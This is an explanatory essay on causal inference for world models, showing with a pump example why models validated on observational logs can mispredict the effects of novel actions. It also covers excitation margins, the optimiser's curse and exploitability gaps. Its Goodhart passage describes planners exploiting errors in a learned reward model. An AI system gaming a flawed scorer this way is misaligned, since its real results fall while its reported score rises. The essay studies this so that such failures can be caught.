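# Predicting the effects of novel actions with world models validated on observations

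## Questions about actions, and what validating a world model tests

A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including what would happen if an agent took a given action. Engineers build world models for robots, vehicles and industrial plant so that a controller can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. A safety check can use the same predictions to reject any action with a harmful predicted result. Both uses depend on predictions about actions that nobody has yet tried. The evidence behind those predictions is usually observational data, meaning records of a system whose human or machine operators chose the actions for their own reasons.

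Whether we can answer a question about an untried action from such records is a problem in causal inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe that field as the study of the effects of interventions, and point out that it needs assumptions that a purely associational analysis does not. Answering such a question with a world model trained on records also requires these assumptions, regardless of the model's size or the number of records.

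*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "world model". In the narrow sense, which goes back to the environment models of reinforcement learning, a world model takes an action as input and supports reasoning about what that action would cause. In the broad sense, it is anything that predicts or generates future states, including a video generator that takes no actions as input. The broad sense spread partly because video is plentiful, while records with reliable action labels are scarce. Novel actions cause trouble only for models in the narrow sense, or for other models used as if they were.

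### What held-out records can test

In ordinary validation, the developer sets some of the records aside, fits the model to the rest, and has it predict the records it has not seen. The developer then compares the predictions with those records, for instance by squared error or by the similarity of predicted and real images. This test is useful because a model that has merely memorised its training data does badly on it.

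Yu and colleagues call this logged-future prediction. It is second from the bottom on their eight-level ladder of evaluations, which runs from visual plausibility up to whether planning with the model improves decisions. They class it as observational because the held-out records come from the same behaviour policy as the training records. The behaviour policy is the rule, known or unknown, that the system's operators used to choose the actions in the data. A model passes if it correctly predicts what followed those actions in the circumstances where people chose them.

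Their survey includes roughly forty works that use world models for control, for evaluating policies or for producing training data. The most common evidence was logged-future prediction and final task success, and many works reported only these two. Task success depends on the effects of actions, but it reflects the quality of the optimiser, the reward model and the data pipeline as well as that of the world model. About a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies in the same order as real or simulated trials. Essentially none measured the gap between predicted and real value for policies that an optimiser had tuned against the model, which is where a planner is most likely to exploit the model's errors.

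A test can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model always predicts from a true history. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts on histories that the model has generated, so early errors feed into later predictions. Yu and colleagues note that many models with good open-loop scores do much worse in closed-loop tests. Even a closed-loop test can check predictions about novel actions only if someone has carried out those actions in the real system or a trusted simulator, so that the outcomes can be compared with the predictions.

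### A pump with an unrecorded cause

Suppose a plant runs many pumps. When experienced operators hear that a pump's bearings are wearing, they throttle the pump (turn it down). The plant's records include only the throttle setting and whether the pump later failed, not the wear.

Throttling a pump makes it less likely to fail. But operators mostly throttle worn pumps, which are the most likely to fail, so in the records throttled pumps may well fail more often than pumps at full speed. A world model trained on these records will associate throttling with failure. It will also do well on held-out records, since the same operators with the same habits produced them. If an automated controller uses the model to pick the setting with the lowest predicted risk, it will run every pump at full speed, including the worn ones that operators would have throttled.

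A structural causal model makes the mistake visible. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition: a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of variables inside the model, and one equation for each inside variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and the background. Each equation, or the part of the world it describes, is a mechanism. With W for wear, A for the throttle setting and Y for failure, the pump has three:

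    W = f_W(U_W)
    A = f_A(W, U_A)
    Y = f_Y(A, W, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable, and in this example they are independent of one another. The equation for A is the operators' behaviour policy.

A causal graph shows only which variables enter which equation. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the pump's graph has arrows from W to A, from W to Y and from A to Y. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. There is no arrow from A to W because throttling the pump does not change the wear it had beforehand. A graph of only the recorded variables would omit W and join A and Y with a two-headed arrow, the usual sign for a shared cause outside the data.

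An intervention, written do(a), sets the action to the value a from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, this replaces the line for A with A = a and leaves the other lines unchanged. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) traces the idea of wiping out an equation to the economists Strotz and Wold, and the do-notation to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrow from W to A, so when the controller takes over the valve, the sound of the bearing no longer affects the setting.

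The two probabilities that the plant's model confuses are now easy to write down:

    P(y | a)     = Σ_w P(y | a, w) P(w | a)
    P(y | do(a)) = Σ_w P(y | a, w) P(w)

P(y | a) is how often the outcome y occurs among the cases in which the operators chose a. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) interprets P(y | do(a)) as how often y would occur if someone enforced a across the whole population. Both average the same risk at each level of wear, but P(y | a) uses the mix of wear among the pumps that operators chose to throttle, while P(y | do(a)) uses the mix among all the pumps. The two mixes would match if the operators had throttled pumps at random.

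Observational records can reverse the ranking of two treatments. In a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give the better treatment only to their oldest patients, none of whom recover, so it looks like the worse one.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort such questions into three levels, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining. They prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

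An observational question is about which outcomes accompany which actions, such as how often pumps fail when operators have throttled them. This is written P(y | a). An interventional question is about the result of imposing an action, such as how often pumps would fail if a controller throttled them, whatever the operators had noticed. This is written P(y | do(a)). A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. For example, if a pump ran at full speed and failed, would it have failed if the operators had throttled it? This is written P(y_a | a′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under action a, given that the action was in fact a′ and the outcome y′.

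A planner needs the interventional answer. It is choosing among actions it has not yet taken and will set the chosen action itself, so the operators' past reasons for choosing that action no longer apply. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, treats verifiers the same way. For safety, the need is if anything greater, because a verifier has to know the chance of harm under every action the agent might take, including those no sensible operator ever took.

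Giving a model the action as an input is not enough to make its predictions interventional. The model learns P(y | h, a), where h is the recorded history. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, call this "only a predictive conditional" unless further conditions hold. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) describes how observational and interventional predictions differ in learned models. When a hidden cause affects both the behaviour policy and the scene, a model can fit its logs by attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and this mistake does not show up in its prediction error.

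Counterfactual answers matter mostly after the event. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat pushed off course by a hidden current. Before the trip, a model can at best predict the result of a given heading by averaging over the currents the boat might meet. Afterwards, one can ask where another heading would have taken the boat in the current it did meet, which helps to tell a bad decision from bad luck. *WhatIf* (2026) states formally that this requires the joint distribution of outcomes across actions, not just a correct distribution for each action. Suppose two fleets of pumps have the same failure rate, whether throttled or not. In one fleet, throttling makes no difference to any pump, while in the other it saves some pumps and ruins as many others. The interventional answers are the same for both fleets, but whether a particular failed pump would have survived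 under the other setting depends on which fleet it belongs to.

Writers on world models often use "counterfactual" loosely. Resani and Shi apply it to the planner's question, which is interventional in Pearl's scheme because the planner has not yet observed an outcome. Yu and colleagues avoid the word for that reason.

### When records determine the effect of an action

An effect is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In Kori and Russo's framing, a quantity is not identified if two candidate models would produce exactly the same data but give different values for it. In that case, collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

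Attempts to predict an action's effect commonly go wrong in two ways. Confounding means that an unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, as wear does for the pump. Lack of support means that the action never appears in the circumstances of interest, so the data have no examples to learn from. Yu proves that hidden confounding can make the effect impossible to identify even when every action appears in the data, and that a missing action can do so even without confounding.

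Estimating an effect directly from the records relies on three standard conditions. Two address these failures, and the third is easy to overlook. Let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow if someone imposed action a.

- **Exchangeability:** among cases with the same recorded history h, the choice of action carries no further information about Y(a). This excludes confounding.
- **Support, or positivity:** P(a | h) is above zero for every action and history in question.
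- **Consistency:** where the records show action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a). This can fail if "throttled" in the log covers several different manoeuvres.

When all of them hold, P(y | h, do(a)) equals P(y | h, a), so an ordinary well-fitted model correctly predicts the effect of intervening. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) similarly states that conditioning on a car's logged manoeuvre is equivalent to intervening only if the manoeuvre carries no information about the world beyond what is in the history the model receives.

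Some systems come close to meeting these conditions. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of an autopilot that steers using the same camera images the model receives, with some random exploration added. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it would break exchangeability, and if the autopilot never turned hard, the data would have no support for a question about a hard turn. Yu and colleagues think that fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots meet the conditions, but models trained on video of people generally do not, because software has to guess the actions from the footage.

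Meeting one of the two main conditions can also make the other harder to meet. If the plant replaced its operators with a fixed rule that set the throttle from recorded readings alone, confounding would disappear, but so would support, because the rule takes only one action in any given circumstance. Human operators vary their actions more, but some of that variation comes from the thing that nobody records. Useful variation is connected to the outcome only through the action, and few plants produce much of it by accident. Where it is scarce, a model's predictions may not depend on the action at all. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a model that takes the action as an input can fit the logged transitions while predicting whatever the behaviour policy usually led to.

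Pearl argues that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding in observational records. He also argues that causal assumptions, unlike statistical ones, cannot be verified without experimental control, even in principle.

### Three kinds of novel action

All of this applies to actions that operators take every day. A novel action is one that the behaviour policy never produced in the relevant circumstances. For example, if operators routinely throttle old pumps but have never throttled a new one, throttling a new one is novel. Actions can be novel in three ways, and each requires different assumptions.

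The simplest kind of novel action is a new value of an action already in the records. Operators have turned pumps down to half speed but never to a tenth, so predicting the effect of running at a tenth requires an assumption about the shape of the mechanism, such as how smoothly the risk of failure changes with speed.

A new combination, sequence or policy can be made entirely of familiar actions. Operators may have throttled each of two pumps on different days but never both at once, and pressure elsewhere in the line may respond quite differently when both are throttled. Predicting the result requires an assumption about how effects combine and, for a sequence, the assumption that the model's state carries forward everything that matters from one step to the next. For policies, Bareinboim and colleagues write do(π) for replacing the old decision rule with a new rule π. They show that an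 agent that copies how often physicians chose each treatment, without seeing what the physicians saw, may not match their results. Similarly, a controller that throttled pumps as often as the operators did, but could not hear the bearings as they could, may not match the operators' results.

Other actions alter a mechanism or introduce a variable that the model lacks. Suppose the agent orders a different lubricant. The equation for failure may change, and the model has no term for the lubricant. As defined, do(a) replaces only the equation for the action, so it does not cover this case. A prediction needs an assumption about which mechanisms stay the same, and evidence from another source about those that change.

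A single action can be novel in more than one way. Running a pump in reverse to clear a blockage means using a speed that no operator has ever set. It may also load the bearing where the oil does not reach, and so change how wear leads to failure. The model's input records only a negative speed, which doesn't show that the mechanism may have changed.

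## Why a perfect fit to observations leaves the effects of actions undetermined

Numbers make the pump example easier to judge. Suppose that 20% of the pumps have worn bearings, and that operators throttle 90% of the worn pumps but only 10% of the sound ones. A worn pump fails 80% of the time at full speed and 40% of the time when throttled. For a sound pump the figures are 10% and 5%. Throttling therefore halves the risk for every pump. Out of 1,000 pumps, this gives:

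| Condition and setting | Pumps | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Worn, throttled | 180 | 72 |
| Worn, full speed | 20 | 16 |
| Sound, throttled | 80 | 4 |
| Sound, full speed | 720 | 72 |

The plant does not record wear, so a model trained on its records can learn only from the totals for each setting. Of the 260 throttled pumps, 76 (29.2%) failed, and of the 740 at full speed, 88 (11.9%) failed. A world model that fits these records perfectly will predict those two rates.

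But if a controller throttled all 1,000 pumps, 80 worn ones and 40 sound ones would fail, or 12%. If it ran them all at full speed, 240 would fail, or 24%. A controller that relied on the model would choose full speed, for which the model predicts a failure rate of 11.9%, but the actual rate would be 24%.

### Other plants with the same records

Someone who knows about the wear can spot the mistake, but no one could find it from the records alone, because a different plant could have produced the same records. In this second plant, bearings never wear, and operators throttle 26% of the pumps to match demand, regardless of the pumps' condition. Throttled pumps tend to overheat, so 29.2% of them fail, compared with 11.9% of those at full speed. Nothing hidden affects both the setting and the outcome, so a controller that imposed each setting would get the same failure rates, and full speed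 is safer in this plant.

In a third plant, the setting has no effect on whether a pump fails. Some unrecorded condition of each pump determines both which setting the operators choose and whether the pump fails, and 16.4% of pumps fail whichever setting a controller imposes.

| Plant | Failures in the records (throttled / full speed) | Failures if a controller throttles every pump | Failures if it runs every pump at full speed |
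|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden wear, throttling helps | 29.2% / 11.9% | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No hidden cause, throttling harms | 29.2% / 11.9% | 29.2% | 11.9% |
| Hidden cause, throttling does nothing | 29.2% / 11.9% | 16.4% | 16.4% |

Correct models of the three plants assign the same probability to every possible log, so they get the same score on training data, held-out data and any other test that uses only such logs.

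Reversing the flow is a harder case, because no operator has ever done it. We could alter two copies of a correct model of the first plant so that one predicts that 1% of reversed pumps will fail and the other predicts that 99% will. Both copies would still fit the records perfectly, even if the log included wear, because no record tests either prediction. A neural network that takes the flow as an input will produce a number for reversed flow, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The records rule out no answers for reversing the flow, though they rule out some for throttling, as a later section on bounds explains.

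### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that the pump is not a special case, because data from one level of question almost never settle a higher one. A higher level collapses to a lower one, for a given system, if every model that agrees with the system at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. If the interventional level collapsed for the pump, any model that fitted the records would also correctly predict the effects of throttling. According to the theorem, the set of structural causal models with any such collapse has measure zero.

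Here, "almost never" means that models with a collapse have measure zero. A structural causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of having a collapse. A collapse can still occur. For example, when one variable copies a coin toss and a second variable copies the first, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

Such exceptions apply only to the step from experiments to counterfactuals. A planner needs the step from observations to interventions, which has no exceptions. For every system, there is another system that matches all of its observational data but differs on the effect of some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove the same result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a framework that also allows infinitely many variables.

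The proof constructs the rival in the same way as the third plant. In the rival, a single hidden variable determines every recorded variable, and no recorded variable affects any other. The probabilities are the same as in the real system, so the records look the same, but intervening on one recorded variable in the rival does not change the rest. If the recorded variables in the real system do not affect one another, the proof instead adds an effect that does not show in the data.

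Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect. In the records, half the patients receive a treatment and half recover, and the two are statistically independent. In one model, the treatment does nothing, so if doctors treated everyone, 50% would recover. In the other, the treatment would save a quarter of the patients, but the hidden factors that define this group also ensure that they never receive it. If doctors treated everyone, 75% would recover. Harm can be hidden in the same way. If an action is dangerous only in hidden conditions in which operators have always avoided it, the log can contain thousands of uses of the action and no sign of the danger.

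The theorem implies that learning about actions from records requires causal assumptions, a point that Bareinboim and colleagues connect with the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". With the right assumptions, it can work even when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose that throttling affected failure only through the temperature of the bearing, which the plant recorded, and that wear affected the temperature only through the operators' choice of setting. The plant could then calculate the effect of throttling with the front-door adjustment formula. But worn bearings usually run hot, so the second assumption would probably be false in this plant.

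### Missing actions and hidden causes

Yu's proof that missing support and hidden confounding are separate problems uses an example of each that is about as small as possible.

Support is missing when the records never include some action. Consider two environments in which the demonstrator always chooses action 0 and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also give 0 in the first environment, but it would give 1 in the second. Both environments produce identical records, so the records can't determine the effect of action 1, even though there is no hidden variable.

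In an example of confounding, a demonstrator sees a fair coin flip that the log omits, and chooses action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The outcome equals the action in one environment, while in the other it depends only on the coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In both environments, the log shows the two actions equally often and an outcome that always matches the action. But if someone imposes action 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment and is 1 only half the time in the second.

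Adding the coin to the log would replace the confounding with a lack of support, because the demonstrator never chose action 1 after tails. The effect of action 1 would remain undetermined. Recording wear works better for the pump because the operators run a tenth of the worn pumps at full speed and throttle a tenth of the sound ones, so the log contains both actions for both kinds of pump.

Yu also calculates how much reward a learner can lose through this ignorance. Suppose a familiar action always yields a reward of 1/2, and an untried action yields 1 in one environment and 0 in another. A learner that has only the records must behave the same way in both. If it takes the untried action with probability p, its expected reward falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second. Whatever p is, the larger of these losses is at least 1/4. A learner that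 copies the demonstrator never takes the untried action, so it can lose 1/2. A single trial of that action would show which environment the learner is in and remove the loss, but in a real plant the trial might wreck a pump.

### Copying operators and comparing actions

The damage a wrong model does depends on how a controller uses it. Yu compares three designs. Behaviour cloning copies the action that the demonstrator would probably have taken. A world-action model, a recent design in robotics, first predicts a likely future and then infers the action that goes with it. An action-conditioned world model predicts a separate outcome for each candidate action, and the controller picks the action with the best predicted outcome.

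Yu proves that a world-action model chooses each action exactly as often as behaviour cloning does, even though it appears to plan because it predicts the future before it acts. This holds if the model learns perfectly from the same demonstrations and samples futures as often as they occur there. In the pump records, for example, 16.4% of pumps fail and 83.6% survive. Operators had throttled 46.3% of those that failed and 22.0% of those that survived. A world-action model that samples a future and then the matching action will therefore throttle 26% of the pumps, which is the operators' overall rate.

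The model cannot hear the bearings, so it throttles its 26% at random. Counting only failures, and ignoring the output lost by throttling, the designs compare as follows:

| Controller | Pumps throttled | Pumps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, who hear the bearings | 26% | 16.4% |
| Behaviour cloning or a world-action model | 26%, at random | 20.9% |
| Action comparison, using the rates in the records | none | 24.0% |
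| Action comparison, using the true effects | all | 12.0% |

Comparing actions gives the best result when the model predicts their effects correctly and the worst when it reproduces only the rates in the records. Imitation limits the damage by keeping the controller close to what the operators did. Restricting the world-action model to futures in which the pump survives does not help either. It would throttle 22.0% of the pumps, and 21.4% would fail.

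Yu points out that engineers can apply Bayes' rule to the two predictions of a perfectly trained world-action model to get a model that compares actions. This recovers P(y | h, a), the outcome rate for each action in the records. Whether that rate is also the effect of imposing the action still depends on exchangeability, support and consistency.

### When the log contains the whole state

Recording all the information operators use makes it possible to determine the effects of throttling in the first plant. Once the log includes wear, it shows that worn pumps fail 40% of the time when throttled and 80% at full speed, while sound pumps fail 5% of the time when throttled and 10% at full speed. Averaging these rates, weighted by the shares of worn and sound pumps, gives the true effects of the two actions, a 12% failure rate with throttling and 24% at full speed.

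With wear in the log, exchangeability holds, so the throttled worn pumps can stand in for all worn pumps.

The reply fails for actions that the operators never took. If they never reversed a pump's flow, even a complete record of wear, temperature and pressure contains no example of what happens when it is reversed. The effects of rare actions are identifiable, though a model may estimate them badly from so few cases. Yu adds that a controller which optimises its choices may reach histories that the demonstrator never visited. A model's predictions for those histories may still be wrong even if its predictions are correct where the records have support.

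Engineers also have to know that the plant's log is complete. If the controller was software, they can check this by listing its inputs. Human operators may respond to a noise or a smell that they would not think to report, and the second plant shows that the log may contain no sign of this.

### More data and larger models

Data on another million pumps would only fix the 29.2% and the 11.9% more precisely.

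A larger model does not help either. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that structural causal models built from neural networks can reproduce any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, including all its interventional and counterfactual answers. They also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem applies to these networks, so a large enough network trained on enough records can still give wrong answers about the effects of actions. A network flexible enough to represent the first plant can also represent the second and the third, and the records provide no basis for choosing among them. Building a causal graph into the network as a constraint does help. Their algorithm then checks whether the graph and the data together determine the effect, and estimates it if they do.

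Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, find the same limit in agents that coordinate several software modules. Their example is a shopping agent that works with a payment service and a delivery service. The agent's world model may learn from past orders that a shipment follows a payment update, and still mispredict what happens when the agent changes a payment itself. If a hidden factor influences both the action in one module and the later state of another, even the model that best predicts the records will have some minimum error when predicting the effects of interventions. In the linear case they analyse, this minimum grows with the square of the hidden factor's strength. The error then passes to later modules, which can amplify, reduce or cancel it.

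In a simulation with known causes, the mean squared error of the observational model rose from 0.043 to 16.309 as the hidden factor's influence grew from zero to its maximum. A model that had the true causal graph kept its error at about 0.040. In a separate test, the gap between the two models shrank from 0.254 to 0.132 as the observed action became a better proxy for the hidden factor. Recording a good proxy for the hidden factor can therefore remove part of the error.

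Song and Cai's results on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. On customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, their causal method succeeded 54.86% of the time, against 33.33% for an agent with an observational world model. But in a related test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate from 45% to 75% without changing the causal graph, so how the task was presented may account for much of the gain. Their method also treats each action that a module executes as an intervention, which is safe only if no hidden factor influenced the choice of action.

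Collecting more data can help when the new data differ in kind. Records from other plants might include wear, or come from operators who throttle pumps for reasons unrelated to wear. A small dataset with either feature would be more useful than a huge one that lacks both.

### Models that have read about experiments

Large language models complicate the argument because their training data are not purely observational. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific writing is full of claims about interventions, such as what happens when someone holds a variable fixed. Language models can learn causal regularities from these claims because the writers understood the causes.

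This is an exception because the hierarchy theorem limits what follows from observational knowledge, and a report of a trial in which engineers throttled pumps at random is interventional knowledge. A model that has learned the trial's result has information that the plant's own records could not provide. But for an unprecedented action, no such report exists from the system in question. Reports of similar actions elsewhere help predict its effects only with further assumptions about how the systems differ.

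Training on records of experiments can also teach a model how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to copy an expert in simulated systems of five variables. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples but was a main influence on it in the test systems. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, also applied experimental strategies to new cases after a few worked examples with explanations.

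Lampinen and colleagues stress that the agent had to intervene at test time, and that observing the new system was not enough. The agent had learned from passive data how to find out what an action does, but a safety check on an unprecedented action requires a prediction before anyone has tried it.

General causal knowledge is also insufficient without accurate local facts. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that determining the effects of actions requires both causal assumptions and the correct observational distribution. For example, a model might learn from text that throttling halves the risk of failure at any level of wear. It could then predict which setting is safer, but without the plant's own rates of wear and failure, it could not determine whether the risk under throttling was 12% or 1%.

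Even a model that has both observational and interventional evidence may base its predictions on the wrong kind. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on synthetic systems in which a hidden cause reversed the apparent direction of an effect, as wear does for the pump. When the prompt contained observational records, raising the share of interventional examples in training from none to all did not improve the models' predictions of that direction.

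Xun then kept all the training examples interventional and varied the records in the prompt. With only observational records, the model got the direction backwards in 29 of 50 systems. With a mixture of observational and experimental records, it got the direction backwards in 19. With only experiments on the relevant variable, it got the direction right in 41 and backwards in 4, about as many as chance variation in the records would produce. Deleting the observational records from the mixed prompts largely restored the correct direction, but doubling the number of experiments did not.

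The pattern persisted in a model with 0.93 billion parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. Xun's result shows that a model given experimental evidence may not use it, but does not establish how often the largest models make the same mistake. A frontier model that received the pump records might well suspect that operators throttle the pumps that sound worn. That would be a causal assumption drawn from general knowledge. It would be correct for the first plant and wrong for the second, and the model could not tell from the records which plant they came from.

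## How thin coverage turns small errors into large ones

When operators take an action only rarely or in small amounts, enough records would still determine its effect. But with a realistic amount of data, a model can predict the effects of common actions almost perfectly and be badly wrong about rare ones.

Suppose a software controller sets a pump's throttle from the bearing's recorded temperature. Let z be the temperature (measured from its average), a the amount of throttling, and z′ the temperature an hour later:

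    z′ = 0.9z − 0.4a + noise

The bearing cools slowly on its own and faster when throttled, as in z′ = 0.9z − 0.4a + noise, where z is its temperature, z′ is its temperature one step later, and a is the amount of throttling. If the controller always throttles in exact proportion to the temperature, so that a = z in suitable units, the equation becomes z′ = 0.5z + noise. The records are enough to estimate the 0.5, but not how much of the cooling is due to throttling. An equation in which throttling does nothing (z′ = 0.5z + noise) and one in which it heats the bearing (z′ = 0.1z + 0.4a + noise) fit the records just as well. If the controller left a hot bearing (z = 1) unthrottled, the three equations would predict average temperatures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at the next step.

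In general, if z′ = Az + Ba + noise and the controller follows the exact rule a = Kz, then z′ = (A + BK)z + noise. The data determine only the sum A + BK, known as the closed-loop map because it describes the system with its controller attached, so a change in A can cancel any error in B. Random variation in the throttle would make it possible to estimate A and B separately, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the amount of variation.

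### The excitation margin

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) works out this dependence for a model that receives observations, such as camera images, instead of the state. The hidden state follows the equation above, except that z and a can each have several components. States, actions and noise are Gaussian. The model has to learn both how to recover the state from an observation and how actions change the state.

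The excitation margin, ρ, is the variance of the behaviour policy's actions in a given state, taken in the direction in which they vary least. It equals the smallest eigenvalue of the actions' covariance matrix in that state. For example, operators might open and close two valves often, but nearly always together. The records would then show plenty of variation in the total flow but very little in the difference between the valves, and ρ would measure the variation in the difference.

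The best possible model recovers the true state, up to a rotation or reflection, and the correct average effect of every action if two conditions hold. The first is that ρ is above zero. The second is that each component of the state is more predictable from one step to the next than any nonlinear distortion of the state. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, had already proved a similar result about recovering the state for a training method that does not use actions.

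Real models always have some excess error, meaning mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any d above zero, some model has an excess error of d on familiar behaviour and d/ρ on a wider set of actions. The wider set has the same average action in each state as familiar behaviour, but a variance of one in every direction.

The proof constructs such a model by adding an error to the correct prediction. The error is √(d/ρ) times the action's departure from its usual value in the least-varied direction, so the squared error is d/ρ times the squared departure. The squared departure averages ρ under the behaviour policy and one under the wider set of actions, so the mean squared error is d under the behaviour policy and d/ρ under the wider set.

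When a policy chooses actions by a fixed rule and adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the margin is σ². If σ is 0.1, the margin is 0.01, and an error of 0.001 on familiar behaviour can grow to 0.1 on other actions.

In the pump example, suppose the controller adds noise of 0.1 to its rule, and the temperature and the throttle each have an overall variance of one. The model z′ = 0.585z − 0.084a gives throttling only about a fifth of its true cooling effect, yet its average squared error is only 0.001 above the unavoidable noise variance of about 0.75. An engineer comparing this model with the true equation would need about 12,000 held-out records before the difference in average squared error reached twice its standard error. More data helps slowly here, whereas it doesn't help at all when the records leave the effect undetermined.

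The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. It also does not set an upper limit, because a model with nonlinear errors could do worse for the same d.

### Tests and limits of the theory

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions. The models observed these systems through four different nonlinear distortions, and each model learned from 100,000 transitions. The experiments varied σ from zero to one, which changed how much the actions varied within a given state but not their overall spread. A histogram of the actions in a log can therefore show a wide spread even when coverage is thin.

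At zero noise, the models predicted familiar behaviour accurately but made large errors on a broader set of actions. They also could not separate A from B. Both problems shrank as the noise increased. The models recovered the state well at every noise level, so the errors came from thin coverage of actions.

In a planning test, each model picked from the same 210 six-step action sequences the one it predicted would end nearest a goal. The experimenters then calculated where that sequence would actually end. The distance from this endpoint to the goal, averaged over 180 reachable goals, fell sharply as coverage improved and was almost zero at the best coverage.

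The theory assumes that every observation contains the whole state, which rules out unrecorded wear. It also assumes linear dynamics, so that the effect of a large change can be predicted from small variations around the usual setting. A pump that seizes below a certain oil flow would break this assumption. The theory covers only average outcomes, but the chance of a seized bearing matters for safety, and it could be very different for two throttle settings that lead to the same average temperature.

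The margin can also be misleading outside the Gaussian setting because it averages the spread of actions over all states. This is harmless when the spread is the same in every state. In a real plant, the average spread could be large even though operators always did the same thing in a dangerous state.

### Why planners make the errors worse

A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and this search favours actions whose outcomes the model overrates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten throttle settings all carry a true failure risk of 12%, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten predictions averages about 8.9%. With a thousand settings, it averages about 5.5%. The predictions are unbiased for each setting, but the planner picks the setting whose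 risk the model underestimates most.

The model's errors are usually largest for actions that are rare in its data, so those actions are more likely to receive the most extreme predictions. A planner that searches widely will therefore tend to choose actions for which there is little evidence.

Yu and colleagues propose measuring this with an exploitability gap:

    gap = return the model predicts for the optimised policy − return the policy achieves

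The return is the total reward, and the optimised policy is one that a planner or training process has tuned against the model. A large positive gap means the optimiser has found behaviour that succeeds in the model but fails in reality.

A few bad predictions can cause a large gap between a policy's score in a world model and its score in reality. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, by Li, Lee and colleagues, describes a policy for the video game Pong that scored 21 in its world model but 15 in a version of the game that stood in for reality. In that version, the screen went black on 15 of about 1,750 steps, and only two of the blackouts caused the drop in score. Prediction error averaged over all the steps would give almost no weight to those two.

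*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model can be wrong without misleading a planner. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that a model must reverse at least one pair of policies unless it orders them all correctly or rates them all equal. A model therefore cannot miss only some of the differences between policies without also reversing at least one pair. The result requires a continuous range of policies, and it still holds when the planner considers only near-optimal ones.

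Small reversals may not matter, so the same work calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking a large one. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, and let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. The safe horizon, in steps, is:

    H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.01 and the designer will tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward, H is 11 steps. With a model a hundred times more accurate, H is still only 101 steps. The formula also requires the largest error over all actions, including rare ones, which an average error on held-out records does not provide.

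Planning does not always produce errors this large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that the planner's short horizon probably helped, and that replanning at every step may have corrected some errors.

Replanning does not reliably fix this problem, though. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners that scored their plans with a reward function learned from human preferences. The reward was learned rather than the dynamics, but a planner can exploit errors in either. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task but one. In a drawer task, the learned scorer's estimate rose as the true return fell. In other cases, the planner kept choosing plans that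 looked good at first but did not hold up once it replanned.

### What evaluations of robot world models test

The ladder that Yu and colleagues use to sort evaluations helps to show which tests could catch these errors.

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the predicted video look real? |
| 1 | Does the prediction match a held-out record? |
| 2 | Does it match the instruction and the scene? |
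| 3 | Does it obey everyday physics? |
| 4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
| 5 | Does the model predict rewards, success and failure correctly? |
| 6 | Does it rank a fixed set of policies as real trials do? |
| 7 | Does using it lead to better decisions? |

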